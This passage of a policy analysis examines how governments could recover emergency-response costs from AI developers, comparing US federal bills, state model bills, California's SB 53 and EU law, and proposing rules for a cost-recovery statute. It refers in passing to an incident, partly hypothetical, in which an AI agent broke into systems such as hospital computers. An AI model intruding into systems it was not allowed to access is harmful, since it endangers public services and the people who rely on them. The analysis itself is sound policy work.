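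One suggestion from the rapid review is to make it a crime for developers to fail to take reasonable steps against a model's harmful conduct. A court could then convict a company without finding that it had intended a break-in, and could order repayment under the Crimes Act. But prosecutors would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, which is a lot of work to recover A$1.5 million. Parliament would do better to let agencies claim their costs in a civil court as well.

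### Federal bills in the United States

None of the main AI bills in Congress had become law by early December 2026. Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department after learning enough to believe that one had happened. A developer that broke the reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

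If the Medicare breach counted as a loss of control over a model, OpenAI's delay after 12 August could have led to a penalty of up to $26 million, about 25 times the A$1.5 million in the earlier illustration. Australia would have had no claim to this money. The reporting rule also does not require a developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, although that organisation needs to know most urgently.

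The same text would charge fees to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The fees would cover only the cost of running a register of developers. Congress could extend them to cover emergency exercises and specialist staff, much as FEMA charges nuclear plants.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the new version with two other proposals and find it the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

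The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, has the most ambitious liability rule. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would remove the problem of intent. A public hospital whose computers an agent disabled would clearly be a third party, but a county that delivered water to the hospital might not be, because the agent did nothing to the county. A judge could still apply the free public services rule unless the final text mentions response costs.

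The draft would let states fill that gap. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says the bill would set minimum rules that states can add to, with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe no fee, insurance requirement or duty to repay response costs in the bill. A licence would be a convenient way to impose all three. The Coast Guard keeps a tanker out of port if its owner can't show that it can pay for a spill, and a licensing agency could likewise refuse approval to a developer that can't show it can pay for an incident.

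Trahan has also written a liability proposal, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it as a draft to help those harmed by AI recover damages. How much it would help public responders would depend on whether money spent on an emergency counts as harm.

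The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI. The US attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could sue developers over defective systems, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Foreign developers would have to name someone in the United States to receive legal papers, which would make it easier to sue them. The bill would also cover harm from before it became law, so a state might be able to sue over an earlier incident.

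Other Senate drafts would impose a duty of care, a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes one that would apply to both developers and deployers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another that combined a duty of care with federal power to block unsafe models. Krauss's objection to response claims would still apply, because a duty to avoid harming the public is not clearly a duty to spare the government the cost of helping.

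The second draft would also override state AI laws. If Congress used broad wording, it could override a state's cost-recovery statute without replacing it. A federal law that overrides state safety rules should expressly leave states free to recover what they spend.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill raises the same concern. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the bill's rules on outside evaluators, its limits on state laws and how hard it would be to get a court to block a model. The article describes no provision on liability, fees, insurance or repayment. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

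The draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports. A high threshold makes some sense for a power that could shut down a company's main product. The same threshold would be useless in a cost-recovery law, because none of the public responses described so far came close to that level.

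### State proposals and EU law

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, would make the most advanced developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The harm must involve at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The developers that built the model would be jointly and severally liable, and could not shift that liability to their customers by contract. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that this would encourage developers to make models safe before releasing them.

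The hypothetical incident would qualify, because it disrupted hospitals and water supplies. Private victims would gain a much stronger claim. The government's claim would be weaker, because the bill has no clause naming public response costs, and under the common law a government usually can't recover those costs without one. The attorney general could ask for "other appropriate relief", and a court might decide that this includes repayment of response costs, but a city could not count on it.

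The attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, or of any amount if critical infrastructure was disrupted. A court could in theory set the penalty at $300 million to match the response cost, but the penalty would probably bring in nothing if the developer went into liquidation. The bill does not require insurance, so the developer's $1 billion would still be the most anyone could collect from it.

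Adding one sentence that defines harm to include reasonable public response costs would fix much of this. The legislature would also need a separate, lower threshold for these costs, because otherwise a county could recover them after a catastrophe but not after an ordinary break-in.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published their safety protocols. A state that passed such a law should at least exclude its own response costs from the protection, or taxpayers would pay for accidents the developer could have prevented with ordinary care.

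California's SB 53 does not let public bodies recover response costs. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, mainly for violations involving a developer's reports, its published safety framework or its compliance with that framework. A developer that reported a serious incident on time and followed its own framework would owe nothing under the law, however much the emergency response cost.

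The EU's AI Act also relies on fines. The developer of a general-purpose model can owe a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €300 million. The Act gives fire services and hospitals no right to any of that money.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats AI software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. But only individuals can claim compensation, which covers injuries, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A public health insurer may be able to take over an injured patient's claim, but a city that paid for an evacuation has no individual's claim to take over. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in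 2025.

### Objections from open-weight developers

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make a company that publishes a model's weights strictly liable, for five years after release, for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or of any model derived from it. A developer that published a model in 2027 could face a ruinous claim in 2031 if a stranger removed the model's safeguards and such harm followed.

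The institute's bill covers only developers that have used an enormous amount of computing power, so most universities and hobbyists would owe nothing. The harm must be both catastrophic and foreseeable, and liability ends after five years. One argument for holding the developer liable is that it chose to release the model in a way it could not reverse, knowing that other people would modify it.

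A separate clause could let claimants get around those limits. It makes frontier developers strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, with no time limit. A claimant could rely on it after five years and argue that the open-weight clause only supplements this general rule. The drafters should make clear which clause controls.

The bill also exempts smaller companies that build on a frontier model. A small firm could deliberately remove a model's safeguards and owe nothing under the bill, while the original developer paid for the damage. The firm might be liable under other laws, but it would probably have little money. Exempting downstream companies is reasonable if they had no way to test or control the model, but the exemption should not protect a company that removed safeguards.

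Open-weight developers also argue that liability at home would push users towards foreign models whose makers are beyond the reach of US law. The AI LEAD Act's rule on foreign developers would help hold companies liable if they want to sell in the United States, but users could still download free models from foreign websites. This is a good reason to keep the burden on domestic publishers modest, particularly for response costs, which an industry fund could pay instead.

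The European Union's new Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. A cost-recovery law could make the same exception, but it should treat a release as commercial if the developer uses it to win paying customers.

### What a cost-recovery law should contain

The law should apply when a public official reasonably believes that an AI system is causing harm or poses a serious threat. The developer or deployer should owe money only if investigators later find that its system materially contributed to the emergency. It should then be strictly liable, with a defence if it took reasonable steps to prevent misuse by third parties. An exception should cover cases where researchers use AI to find a security flaw and report it responsibly, so that OpenAI and Google, for example, would not have to pay for the PHP repairs.

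Recoverable costs should include containment, investigation, protecting people and restoring systems to their earlier condition, but not upgrades or general policy reviews. Canada's method of counting only extra spending is easy to defend, but in a case like the Medicare breach it would leave out most of the work, because salaried staff did it. A better rule would let agencies charge published hourly rates for staff who had to leave other duties. The law should name federal, state and local bodies as claimants.

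An agency should recover costs that were reasonable given what it knew at the time. If the agency followed a published response plan and recorded its hours, the company should have to prove that a cost was unreasonable. An independent adjudicator could settle small disputes more cheaply than a court.

Injured people should come before the government if the company cannot pay everyone, but other businesses and their insurers need not. Suppose $400 million of the $2,000 million of private claims in the hypothetical case are for injuries. The developer's $1,000 million would be divided as follows:

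| Claim | All claims rank equally ($ million) | Injured people paid first ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Injured people ($400 million) | 174 | 400 |
| Other private claims ($1,600 million) | 696 | 505 |
| Government ($300 million) | 130 | 95 |

Paying injured people in full would cost the government about $35 million, and its own claim would still be worth something. Only Congress can change the order of payment in a federal bankruptcy, but a state could achieve part of the same effect by promising to hold back its own claim until injured people were paid.

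Developers should get the discount for early notice only if they tell the affected organisation as well as the regulator. Each public body would need an emergency contact that somebody checks day and night, and the developer would have to send enough detail for staff to act on. An email to a public tips address would not qualify. If developers that gave notice within 24 hours paid only a quarter of the cost, OpenAI could have reduced a A$1.5 million bill to A$375,000. After a delay of 29 days, it would have owed the full amount and a penalty.
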